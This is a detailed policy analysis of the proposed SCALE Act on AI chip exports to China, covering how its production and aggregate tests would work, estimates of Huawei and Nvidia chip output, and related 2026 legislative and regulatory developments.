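The cap is less strict than the limit on individual chips because it carries only a presumption of denial. The bill does not specify what would justify overcoming that presumption, so an administration that wanted to sell more chips could approve exports above 5 percent.

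### One score or several

The example gave each chip a single score, but the bill requires at least three metrics and does not specify how to combine them. If a Chinese chip scored 1,000 each for processing, memory and interconnect, an American chip scoring 700, 1,300 and 1,000 would have the same average and pass on a combined score. It would fail if it had to stay within 1,100 on every metric, because its memory score is too high. Nvidia's H20 has a similar profile, with weaker processing and stronger memory.

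Under a third reading, the Act would block a chip's export only if the chip exceeded the limit on every metric. BIS's 2022 rule worked this way, and Nvidia avoided it by slowing down the interconnect.

The text gives some support to each side. The bill uses the phrase "for each metric" in the aggregate test but not in the limit on individual chips, and an exporter could argue that Moolenaar left it out on purpose. The January rule supports the other side. The Bureau of Industry and Security joined its ceilings for processing and memory bandwidth with "and", so a chip must be below both. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* summarised them with "or", which would let in a chip with any amount of processing power as long as its memory was slow enough.

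Testing each metric separately fits the bill's purpose better. Under a combined score, Nvidia could lower performance on the metrics that matter least to its customers and raise it on those that matter most, as it has done since 2022. The choice matters for a chip like the H20. The AI OVERWATCH Act, for example, has separate triggers for processing and memory, and Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, found that the H20 probably does not meet the processing trigger but may meet the memory trigger.

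Testing every metric separately would still miss some differences between chips. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia's newer chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, at about twice their 8-bit speed, while older designs can't use numbers shorter than 8 bits. The extra speed does not raise a chip's total processing performance (TPP), because the numbers are half as long. An American chip with the same TPP as a Chinese one could therefore run a 4-bit model twice as fast. Commerce could add a metric for 4-bit speed when it first draws up the list.

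The bill also doesn't require Commerce to compare chips with chips and servers with servers, though Commerce would surely do so. The limit applies to an "item" of AI hardware, and the bill's definition of AI hardware includes whole computers. A server with eight of chip A would score 8,000, so a careless reading of the bill would permit a single American chip scoring 8,800.

### A limit that may not fall

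The rule against lowering the limit can conflict with the 110 percent rule. In the second row of the first table, B meets 26 percent of demand and the limit is 1,650. If demand then grows by 10 percent, B's share falls to just under 24 percent while A's stays above 27. Only A now passes, so the 110 percent rule caps the limit at 1,100, but the rule against lowering it prevents it from falling below 1,650.

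The rule against lowering the limit begins with the words "In no case", so it would probably take precedence. American companies could then sell a chip 65 percent better than the best Chinese chip that passes the production test. However, the limit of 1,650 is only 10 percent above chip B, and China is still making 260,000 of chip B a year.

The rule does more harm when the original figure was wrong. AI Frontiers warned that a yearly estimate magnifies mistakes, because officials use it to approve or block a whole year of orders and the chips stay in use for years afterwards. Under the SCALE Act, an overestimate would also be harder to correct than an underestimate. Commerce could raise the limit at the next assessment if it had underestimated B's output, but after an overestimate it could not lower the limit from 1,650 until it named a specific threat, and a miscount might not count as one.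 A careful Secretary would therefore set the limit well below 110 percent, which the bill allows.

The rule also seems to clash with the requirement that Commerce refuse every application when no chip passes, but the limit and the refusals are better read as separate. The limit stays at 1,650 on paper while Commerce turns down every application, so both provisions have some effect. If a total refusal instead counted as a limit of zero, Commerce would arguably need a written security finding before refusing.

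That reading makes the following year's limit unclear. If A passes again and B doesn't, the new limit cannot be lower than the one "in effect during the preceding assessment period", but it is doubtful that any limit was in effect while Commerce was refusing everything. If none was, Commerce could start again at 1,100, which would undo the rise to 1,650 after a single year of refusals, without a security finding.

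When the limit uses several metrics, it is also unclear what counts as a lower limit under the rule. If B has a faster processor than A but slower memory, replacing A with B raises the processing figure and lowers the memory figure. Commerce might have to combine B's processing figure with A's memory figure, which would describe a chip that China does not make.

None of this gives exporters much protection. Commerce could leave the limit at 1,650 indefinitely and refuse every application beneath it.

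### Sales that could close the market

If American chips sold well in China, Chinese factories could lose orders and cut production below 25 percent of total demand, which would end the American sales. Strong American sales would not automatically have this effect, because the production test uses Chinese output as a percentage of total demand, not Chinese chips' market share.

At the start of the example, A's output is 300,000 and it needs 250,000 to pass. Suppose American companies sell 150,000 chips in China, within the 182,000 that the aggregate test allows, and A's manufacturer loses 100,000 orders as a result. A's output falls to 200,000, or 20 percent of demand, and B is still at 10 percent. No chip passes, so Commerce refuses all applications the next year. A's manufacturer then regains its customers, output recovers, and A passes again. The American companies can return to the Chinese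 market, but buyers there now have another reason not to rely on them.

This can only happen if American sales displace Chinese ones, as supporters of exports hope. The prices Chinese companies were paying for H200 servers in late 2026 suggest that their domestic suppliers could already sell every good chip they made. In a shortage like that, imports would not reduce Chinese output, and A would keep passing the test. The bill's aim of crowding out Chinese chipmakers therefore conflicts with its production test to the extent that crowding out works.

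Congress could remove the problem by measuring what Chinese factories can make. The present wording, that a chip "is manufactured" at a sufficient volume, points to actual output. That wording also lets A's manufacturer get rid of its competitors by holding production just under 250,000 until the assessment is over. Doing so would be unattractive while chips are scarce, but more attractive in a glut.

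### The five certifications

To avoid a presumption of denial, a company would have to make five certifications, which Moolenaar took from the January rule with few changes. They cover priority for American customers, a cap on exports at half of American sales, military use, laboratory testing, and access to models trained on chips that the buyer rents out. The main difference is that BIS can rewrite its own rule at any time but would be bound by a law. Unlike the rule, the bill does not require a list of remote users or a description of the buyer's physical security. It also does not require the laboratory to test the chips in the United States, a step that helps the government collect its 25 percent tariff under the January rule.

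The promise not to delay American orders or divert factory capacity is the hardest to make honestly. CNAS cites the chief executive of TSMC, who said that advanced manufacturing capacity was "about three times short" of demand. It also notes that SK Hynix, with roughly 60 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, had sold its entire output through 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the January conditions would probably block most or all exports if BIS applied them faithfully, and that Commerce could hardly ever prove a certification knowingly false. BIS then licensed about ten Chinese buyers, which suggests it did not apply the conditions so strictly. A chip weak enough for the moving limit might be easier to certify if a company could make it on older production lines with older memory.

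The promise about military use has a similar weakness. One of the most likely customers is Tencent, which the Defense Department has identified as a Chinese military company. CNAS adds that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won several AI contracts from China's armed forces were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. CNAS suggests requiring chips to verify their location. This could reveal chips that end up at a military site, but not a military customer renting them remotely.

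The cap of half of American sales is simpler to check. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, about 85 percent of them to American customers, so China could receive up to 850,000 under this cap. The bill's wording is slightly careless, because it limits exports to "any entity of concern", and ten Chinese companies might each claim the full 50 percent. The Commerce Department would presumably apply the cap to their combined purchases.

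As under the January rule, a chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero. The same cap would matter more under the SCALE Act, because the moving limit could be far below the performance American data centres want. To sell China 150,000 chips that score 1,100, Nvidia would have to sell 300,000 of the same chips in the US, where buyers could get chips several times better.

Nvidia could get round this with an older chip that once sold well in the United States, since the bill sets no period for counting sales. It could also use graphics cards, which have American buyers, or might argue that a slowed-down version of an American chip is "the same hardware". The January rule prevents that argument by identifying each product by its specifications, which the bill does not do. If none of these worked, Nvidia could still apply for a licence to sell its China-only chip, but it would face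 a presumption of denial even if the chip was within the limit and adversaries' total was under 5 percent.

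## What the limit would be on 2026 data

Based on public figures for 2026, the SCALE Act would probably have produced no limit, and the Commerce Department would have had to refuse every application. To set a limit, the Act requires a single Chinese chip that meets a quarter of yearly demand, and none clearly does. Even a chip within a limit would have faced a presumption of denial, because China's AI hardware comes to well over 5 percent of the American total. That share is well over 5 percent across the range of published estimates. Whether any chip meets a quarter of demand is less certain, because the answer could change depending on how Commerce counts two versions of one Huawei chip.

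### The chips

In 2026, Huawei mainly produced the Ascend 910C and the newer Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage when a model processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It designed the 950DT for decode, the stage when the model generates its answer, which depends more on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks Huawei split the chip this way because it could get plenty of slow memory in China but very little high-bandwidth memory.

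| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 to 12,800 | 3,200 | 784 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | about 4,000 | – | – |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell | 8,000 | 1,600 | no dedicated link |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | 900 |
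| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

The 950 has only about two-thirds of the 910C's processing power. Each chip has two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, but the 950's are about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C. TSMC in Taiwan reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while Huawei relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, for the 950. A large die is more likely to contain a defect, and according to Epoch AI, Huawei chose smaller ones so that SMIC could make enough working dies.

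Other Chinese designers are further behind. The Council on Foreign Relations puts Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100, which gives the TPP of about 4,000 in the table. Chips from T-Head, Alibaba's design unit, have an average TPP of about 2,400, close to the H20's, using the conversion in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*.

Huawei's interconnect figure makes the 950 look better than it is. The figure measures how much data each chip can send into and receive from a shared network of up to 8,192 chips, but a message to a distant chip may have to cross several congested links. Nvidia's network connects only 72 chips, but all of them can exchange data at full speed at once. If Commerce compared only the advertised numbers, the 950 would rank above Nvidia's B300.

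### 110 percent of each Chinese chip

Suppose for the moment that each Huawei chip passed the production test. The highest limit Commerce could set would then be as follows.

| Chip that sets the limit | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect | Nvidia chips above that pass on every metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 13,200 to 14,080 | 3,520 | 862 | RTX Pro 6000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,800 | 1,760 | 2,200 | RTX Pro 6000 |
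| Ascend 950DT | 8,800 | 4,400 | 2,200 | RTX Pro 6000, H20 |

The H20 passes easily on processing in every row. It fails on memory bandwidth against the 910C and the 950PR, and it also misses the 910C's interconnect limit by about 4 percent. Against the 950DT it passes on everything. The chip that Moolenaar wanted to stop in 2025 would therefore become exportable once Huawei made the 950DT in sufficient volume. (Commerce would first have to designate the H20 as AI hardware.)

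The H200 exceeds at least one limit in every row. It exceeds the limits based on the 910C by 12 to 20 percent on processing and 36 percent on memory, and the memory limit based on the 950DT by 9 percent. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case approval of this chip, so the Act would be considerably stricter than the policy in force when Moolenaar introduced it.

The best fit is the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a graphics card for workstations and servers. Epoch AI notes that its processing speed and memory bandwidth match the 950PR's. Its TPP is well above 4,800, the threshold at which a chip now needs a licence. Nvidia also sells it to American customers, which matters because the Act would cap sales to China at half of American sales.

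These results assume that a chip must stay within the limit on every metric. If Commerce instead blocked only chips that exceeded the limit on all three, a limit based on the 950 would allow every Nvidia chip in the table. Even the B300, with almost seven times the 950's processing power, would qualify because its listed interconnect speed is lower.

TPP also overstates the real performance of Huawei's chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, although it has about 80 percent of the H100's TPP. An American chip with 110 percent of the 910C's TPP would have 88 percent of the H100's. If it also performed 88 percent as well as the H100, it would be almost 50 percent faster than the 910C (88 divided by 60), far more than the 10 percent in the bill. Commerce could correct for this by choosing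 a lower multiplier.

### Huawei's output by model

Huawei does not publish its output by model. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026:

- 750,000 950PRs;
- 430,000 910Cs; and
- 320,000 950DTs.

Epoch AI bases its estimates mostly on memory supply, because China can make more logic dies than it has memory for. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and the Ascend chips in its baseline forecast would need at most a third of that. The 950PR figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, and the 910C figure is based mostly on Huawei's remaining stock of Samsung memory. For the 950DT, Epoch AI adds 240,000 chips with Chinese memory to 80,000 with smuggled memory, though it calls the smuggling estimate highly speculative.

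Other estimates of the total differ, though less than they did for 2025. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations assumed 1 million Huawei chips for 2026, with 2 million as a deliberately aggressive case. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026) cites an Institute for Progress forecast of 62,000 to 160,000 "B300-equivalents". Converted by TPP, that is the processing power of roughly 210,000 to 550,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips is relatively high, equal to 880,000 H100s by the same measure.

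Sales in the first half of the year fit its estimate fairly well. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Huawei would have to sell about 930,000 more in the second half to reach 1.5 million. That is a steep increase, but the 950DT was not due until the end of the year.

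### Does any chip meet a quarter of demand?

According to IDC figures reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Nvidia had 34 percent of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28 percent. Nvidia sold 678,000 chips, so the market was about 2 million chips in six months, or 4 million a year. A Chinese chip would need to reach an output of 1 million to pass. The 950PR, which is produced in the largest numbers, is a quarter short of that.

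| How Commerce measures demand | Total | 950PR | 910C | 950DT | Both 950s together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-half sales, doubled | 4.0 million | 19% | 11% | 8% | 27% |
| The same, with Huawei reaching 1.5 million | 4.4 million | 17% | 10% | 7% | 25% (just under) |
| Adding 1 million unfilled orders for H200s | 5.4 million | 14% | 8% | 6% | 20% |
| Leaving out all of Nvidia's sales | 3.0 million | 25% | 14% | 11% | 36% |

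No model passes alone in the first three rows. That would stay true even in the Council on Foreign Relations' aggressive case, in which Huawei makes 1 million 910Cs and 1 million 950s. The extra chips would also enlarge the market, so each of the two models would have about 20 percent of it.

The last column shows how the result depends on whether two versions of one processor count as one item. The bill tests each "individual item of AI hardware" but does not specify this. If they count as one, the 950 has 27 percent of a 4-million-chip market and passes. If Commerce then excluded the 80,000 chips with smuggled memory, the share would drop to just under 25 percent and the 950 would fail. Commerce would also have to choose which version's memory sets the limit, which would determine whether the H20 could be exported.

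The last row is more plausible than it looks, because the bill counts only demand for "AI hardware", and many of Nvidia's Chinese sales may be of chips too weak to meet that definition. IDC did not say which Nvidia chips it had counted, or whether they included advanced ones such as the B300. The chips are very unlikely to have been licensed H200s, which were not delivered in quantity until August. If none of Nvidia's chips counted, the 950PR would be almost exactly at the limit. The same would be true if Huawei had half the market, as the research firm Bernstein had forecast for 2026 in a report described by TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025).

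However, sales are a poor measure of demand in a shortage, and most corrections would make the test harder to pass. The third row counts only about half of the H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by April. IDC's figures also cover only the Chinese market. Feith testified that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had apparently been able to buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for months, through a gap in the rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed on 31 May 2026. Those subsidiaries would be entities of concern under the bill, so their purchases would add to demand. Chip rentals might not count, because the bill's instructions for the metrics refer to entities "who purchase AI hardware".

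The result is less certain when measured by computing power instead of number of chips. The 950PRs have the processing power of about 380,000 H100s, so they would pass if total demand were below the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Huawei's own output accounts for 880,000 of that. If Nvidia's Chinese customers were buying mostly H20s, the total would be around 1.3 million and the 950PR would pass with 28 percent. If they were buying chips with the speed of the RTX Pro 6000, the total would be about 1.8 million and the 950PR would fail with 21 percent. Adding foreign purchases equal to 180,000 H100s would make the 950PR fail even in the H20 case.

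Commerce would most likely still refuse every application, even in a year when Huawei's sales nearly doubled. But the margin is so thin that a Secretary could use published figures to defend either approval or refusal.

### Dies from Taiwan

The bill counts only chips fabricated in mainland China, which is a further problem for the 910C. A teardown found TSMC dies in it, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that TSMC made nearly 3 million dies for the 910C and its predecessor, the 910B, in 2023 and 2024, although export controls prohibited this.

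Those dies could account for a large part of all the Ascend chips of that generation. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two, which makes 1.9 million dies. Another 430,000 910Cs in 2026 would bring the total to about 2.8 million. TSMC could have supplied all of them if no chips were lost in assembly. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth are lost. Huawei would then have needed about 3.5 million dies, and at least half a million would have come from somewhere else, presumably SMIC.

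The number of 910Cs that would qualify is therefore between zero and 430,000, and even 430,000 is too few to pass the production test. The number would matter if Commerce counted computing power and demand turned out to be low, because the 910C could then narrowly pass. The chip would set a processing limit of 13,200 or more, at least 50 percent above the limit the 950 would set. Because the limit would be so hard to lower, a mistake about which dies SMIC made and which TSMC made could last for years.

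### China's total against the 5 percent line

To run the aggregate test, Commerce would need a total for each side. ChinaTalk has published the most detailed count of the Chinese side, covering chips acquired up to about the end of 2025. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's.

| Part of China's total | Median estimate | 90 percent range | Method |
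|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | mainly company filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | simulation from reported cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | company reports and sales estimates |
| Chips used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | simulation from known data centres abroad |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | sum of the rows |

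ChinaTalk's range for the total runs from the sum of the four estimates' low ends to the sum of their high ends. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, they are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so a true 90 percent range would be narrower.

The smuggling estimate is uncertain. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of an alleged plot to divert $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips in servers made by the American company Super Micro. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods, whose results overlap substantially. The first collects allegations of diverted chips and adjusts for false and missing cases, and the second estimates the number of illicit sellers and the size of their deals. Using Epoch AI's median would raise China's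 total to about 3 million.

The number of chips that Chinese companies can use remotely is even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. At the top of that range, Chinese companies could use nearly half of the world's advanced AI chips. That seems very unlikely, but cloud companies do not publish the figures that would rule it out.

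Two checks weakly support ChinaTalk's total. In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated the computing power China would need to train and run its models and also arrived at about 2.8 million, though its author admits to a lot of guesswork. According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit speed, as seems likely, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

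The American total is hard to find because researchers usually record who owns chips rather than where they are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million. That figure includes chips they keep abroad and leaves out chips that other American companies own at home. The Foundation for American Innovation estimates that the United States has three-quarters of the world total, which would be 15 million.

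Commerce can tell without an exact figure that China's AI computing power is above 5 percent of the American total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. The American total is smaller than the world total, so China's computing power must be a higher percentage of the American total.

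| China's total (H100-equivalents) | If the United States has 15 million | If it had all 20 million in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 1 million (legally owned only) | 7% | just over 5% |
| 1.8 million (ChinaTalk, low end) | 12% | 9% |
| 2.8 million (ChinaTalk, median) | 19% | 14% |
| 4.8 million (ChinaTalk, high end) | 32% | 24% |

The narrowest count could fall below 5 percent if Commerce left out the H20, which makes up about 220,000 of the H100-equivalents, and ignored every smuggled and rented chip. More than 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would also have to be in the United States. The bill does not allow Commerce to ignore every smuggled and rented chip, since it counts all hardware "installed" in China, however it got there.

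If Commerce designated the H20 as AI hardware, China's share would be even larger when measured by memory bandwidth. The 1.5 million H20s in ChinaTalk's figure have the processing power of about 220,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 1.8 million. That bandwidth is more than twice the limit of 750,000 H100s (5 percent of 15 million), without counting China's other chips.

Chips added during 2026 would not have brought China below the line either. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents that year, more than all the leading designers had sold by the end of 2025. If three-quarters of those went to American data centres, the United States would have about 32 million, and the 5 percent line would be at 1.6 million. China already had more than that within its borders a year earlier, by ChinaTalk's median estimate, and Huawei was adding another 880,000. Even if BIS's November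 rule on remote access had stopped all renting, China would have been at about 8 percent, or 6 percent at the low end of ChinaTalk's ranges.

Nearly every export would therefore have faced a presumption of denial, whatever limit applied to individual chips.

### The gap in 2027 and after

Forecasters broadly agree that Nvidia is pulling further ahead of Huawei in processing power. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that the best American chips were five times as powerful as China's and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Feith gave the Senate almost the same figures in June 2026, and Epoch AI estimates the gap at nearly 7 times now and 17.5 times in 2027.

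The three sources are not fully independent, since Feith cites the Council on Foreign Relations for his figure of 17, and Epoch AI also relies on plans that Nvidia and Huawei have published. Epoch AI's figure of 17.5 is the speed of Nvidia's Rubin chip divided by that of Huawei's Ascend 950 (35 to 2). The Council on Foreign Relations expected the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027, but Huawei now plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of that year and the 960PR in the third, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). Huawei plans to double performance with each generation. If the 960 achieves this on time, Rubin will be closer to 9 times as fast as Huawei's best chip.

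Huawei would catch up in memory bandwidth with the chips Nvidia sold in 2026. Its 960DT is due to have 9,600 gigabytes per second, 2.4 times as much as the 950DT, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is more than the B300 has, but less than the 22,000 Rubin will have.

Chips already sold also provide evidence of progress. Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks sold more in the first half of 2026 than a year before, while Nvidia's sales in China fell by 44 percent. Huawei told a conference in September that customers had installed more than 1,000 of its 910C "supernodes", according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 chips each, that would be at least 384,000 910Cs. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей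 Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first computing cluster built on the 950DT began work in November and is meant for customers outside China. This is evidence against the Council on Foreign Relations' view that China was very unlikely to spare scarce chips for foreign markets, although a single $150 million project proves little.

Most of this progress is in volume and in running finished models. Li (2026) makes that distinction in the headline *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Chinese commentators make it too. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), analysts told the state newspaper Global Times that Huawei and Cambricon chips could already handle many inference tasks, and that the gap with the H200 was narrowing. One of them, Xiang Ligang, accepted that the gap between the best American and Chinese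 AI models could last "for quite some time". The forecasts and the evidence of progress can both be right, because the moving limit depends on the chips China makes in volume, while the forecasts compare those chips with Nvidia's best.

The 960DT would raise that limit substantially. Its TPP should be about 16,000, so Commerce could set the processing limit at 17,600 and the memory limit at 10,560. The H200 would then pass on every metric if the 960DT's interconnect is at least as fast as the 950's. The B300 would fail only on processing.

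The obstacle is volume, because supplying a quarter of even the 2026 market would require Huawei to make a million 960DTs, each with 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. That is twelve times as much memory as Epoch AI thinks Chinese factories supplied for Huawei's chips in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, which would be about a million chips as powerful as the 960. That would be enough for a quarter of the market only if demand did not grow between 2026 and 2028.

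However, a widening gap would eventually make the aggregate test easier to pass. The Institute for Progress estimated that without American exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. Suppose that ratio continued and Chinese companies rented no more than they did at the end of 2025. China would then fall below 5 percent once the American total reached about 130 million H100-equivalents, nearly nine times its level at the end of 2025. At the threefold yearly growth the Center for a New American Security estimates, that would take about two years. The presumption of denial would therefore lift when China was furthest behind, but the production test might still require Commerce to refuse every sale.

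## April to December 2026: the bill waits while other chip controls advance

The SCALE Act had made no progress by early December 2026. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026*, listed no cosponsors in June and no action beyond the bill's introduction. PolicySoup's *H.R. 8306 (119th) Bill Overview* still showed it in committee in August. There is no sign of a hearing or a matching Senate bill. Over the same months, three other chip bills won enough support to be added to the annual defence bill, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) twice tightened the rules for Chinese companies that buy or rent American chips abroad.

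### Left off the committee's list

On 22 April, a week after Moolenaar introduced the bill, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on 22 bills, most of them about export controls, and approved them all. The committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) does not list the SCALE Act. The bill's late arrival only partly explains its absence, because the committee took up H.R. 8320, which is newer than Moolenaar's H.R. 8306. But H.R. 8320 was a much simpler bill, about how American diplomats prepare for certain international conferences.

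Moolenaar also lacked allies on the SCALE Act, although the Chip Security Act, which he helped introduce in May 2025, gained 30 cosponsors from both parties. The SCALE Act may have offered too little to both members who want a ban and chip companies. Those members have reason to dislike a limit that rises with Chinese production, and the companies would get no promise of a licence in return for accepting it.

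The bill lapses if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027, when the current two-year term ends. Moolenaar could reintroduce it, but he would be in a weaker position because Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections, so he will lose his chairmanship. The House must vote to re-establish a select committee in each new Congress, so Democrats will also decide whether his committee continues.

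The new majority is unlikely to want looser chip controls. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, introduced a bill in December 2025 to prohibit sales of the most advanced AI chips, including the H200, to countries of concern. Based on 2026 figures, the SCALE Act would also block the H200. The two bills would differ in effect only if Chinese chips improved enough to raise the SCALE Act's limit.

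### Three bills with more support

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, a chip bill from its chairman, Florida Republican Brian Mast, in January 2026. The vote was 42 to 2, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The bill sets two performance thresholds. Chips above the lower one would need an export licence, and companies could not sell chips above the higher one to countries of concern. Meeks said this would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for at least two years. Congress could also block individual licences for less powerful chips by joint resolution. Mast compared this to the controls on foreign sales of military equipment.

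The committee avoided taking a direct position on H200 sales to China, which President Trump had just decided to allow. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a statement that these sales endangered national security, but the Republicans voted it down. Mast said the statement would disregard the security conditions that the bill placed on sales.

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. It would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of advanced chips after export, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act*.

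The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips, including those from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their export controls with America's. If they did not make enough progress, Commerce would impose controls unilaterally, MeriTalk reported. The committee approved the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8. Moolenaar was an original cosponsor.

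If Congress later passed the SCALE Act, either bill would change how it worked. Location data would help Commerce count smuggled chips, but only those exported under the new requirement. The MATCH Act would probably slow Chinese chip production, so the moving limit would rise more slowly. If no Chinese chip passed the production test, Commerce would refuse every application, and China would lose access to both the chips and the chipmaking machines. Denying China both makes sense as a way to restrain its AI industry but would do little to keep it reliant on American hardware.

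### Two rules on Chinese companies abroad

While the bill waited, BIS moved on 31 May to stop sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China. The October 2023 rule had already required licences for buyers headquartered in China, wherever they were located. Some of the later confusion may date from May 2025, when the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that this left doubt about parts of that rule that had restated earlier guidance.

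Moolenaar welcomed the change on 2 June in a statement published by the House Select Committee on the CCP. He said that a Chinese company anywhere in the world is subject to China's national security laws, and should never get chips that its parent company cannot legally buy. He also said that his SCALE Act "complements this action by creating a clear export control standard". That description is fair, because the May guidance clarified which buyers the controls cover, and his bill would determine how good a chip those buyers could have.

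Chinese companies could still rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. BIS filed a rule to address this on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by splitting the work between them.

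Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many buyers with American headquarters. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so the details may change.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, calls the rule BIS's biggest technology control of Trump's second term. It reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, and that the rule came days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

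### The Nvidia affair

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) also described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026). Leaks had revealed his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive who was suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

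Rhodium Group also cites reports that Commerce paused its Megaspeed inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. On 23 November, after the scandal broke, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List.

Huang is Nvidia's chief executive again, although articles from mid-November describe him as its former head. The board voted unanimously on 22 November to reinstate him and announced the decision the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Restores Jensen Huang as CEO After 11-Day Leadership Gap* (2026). An independent investigation continues. The board said information from the US government had left it confident that he posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, 2026).

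Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He told senators he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but said that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In his prepared statement, he said Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to any company that diverted them to China (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

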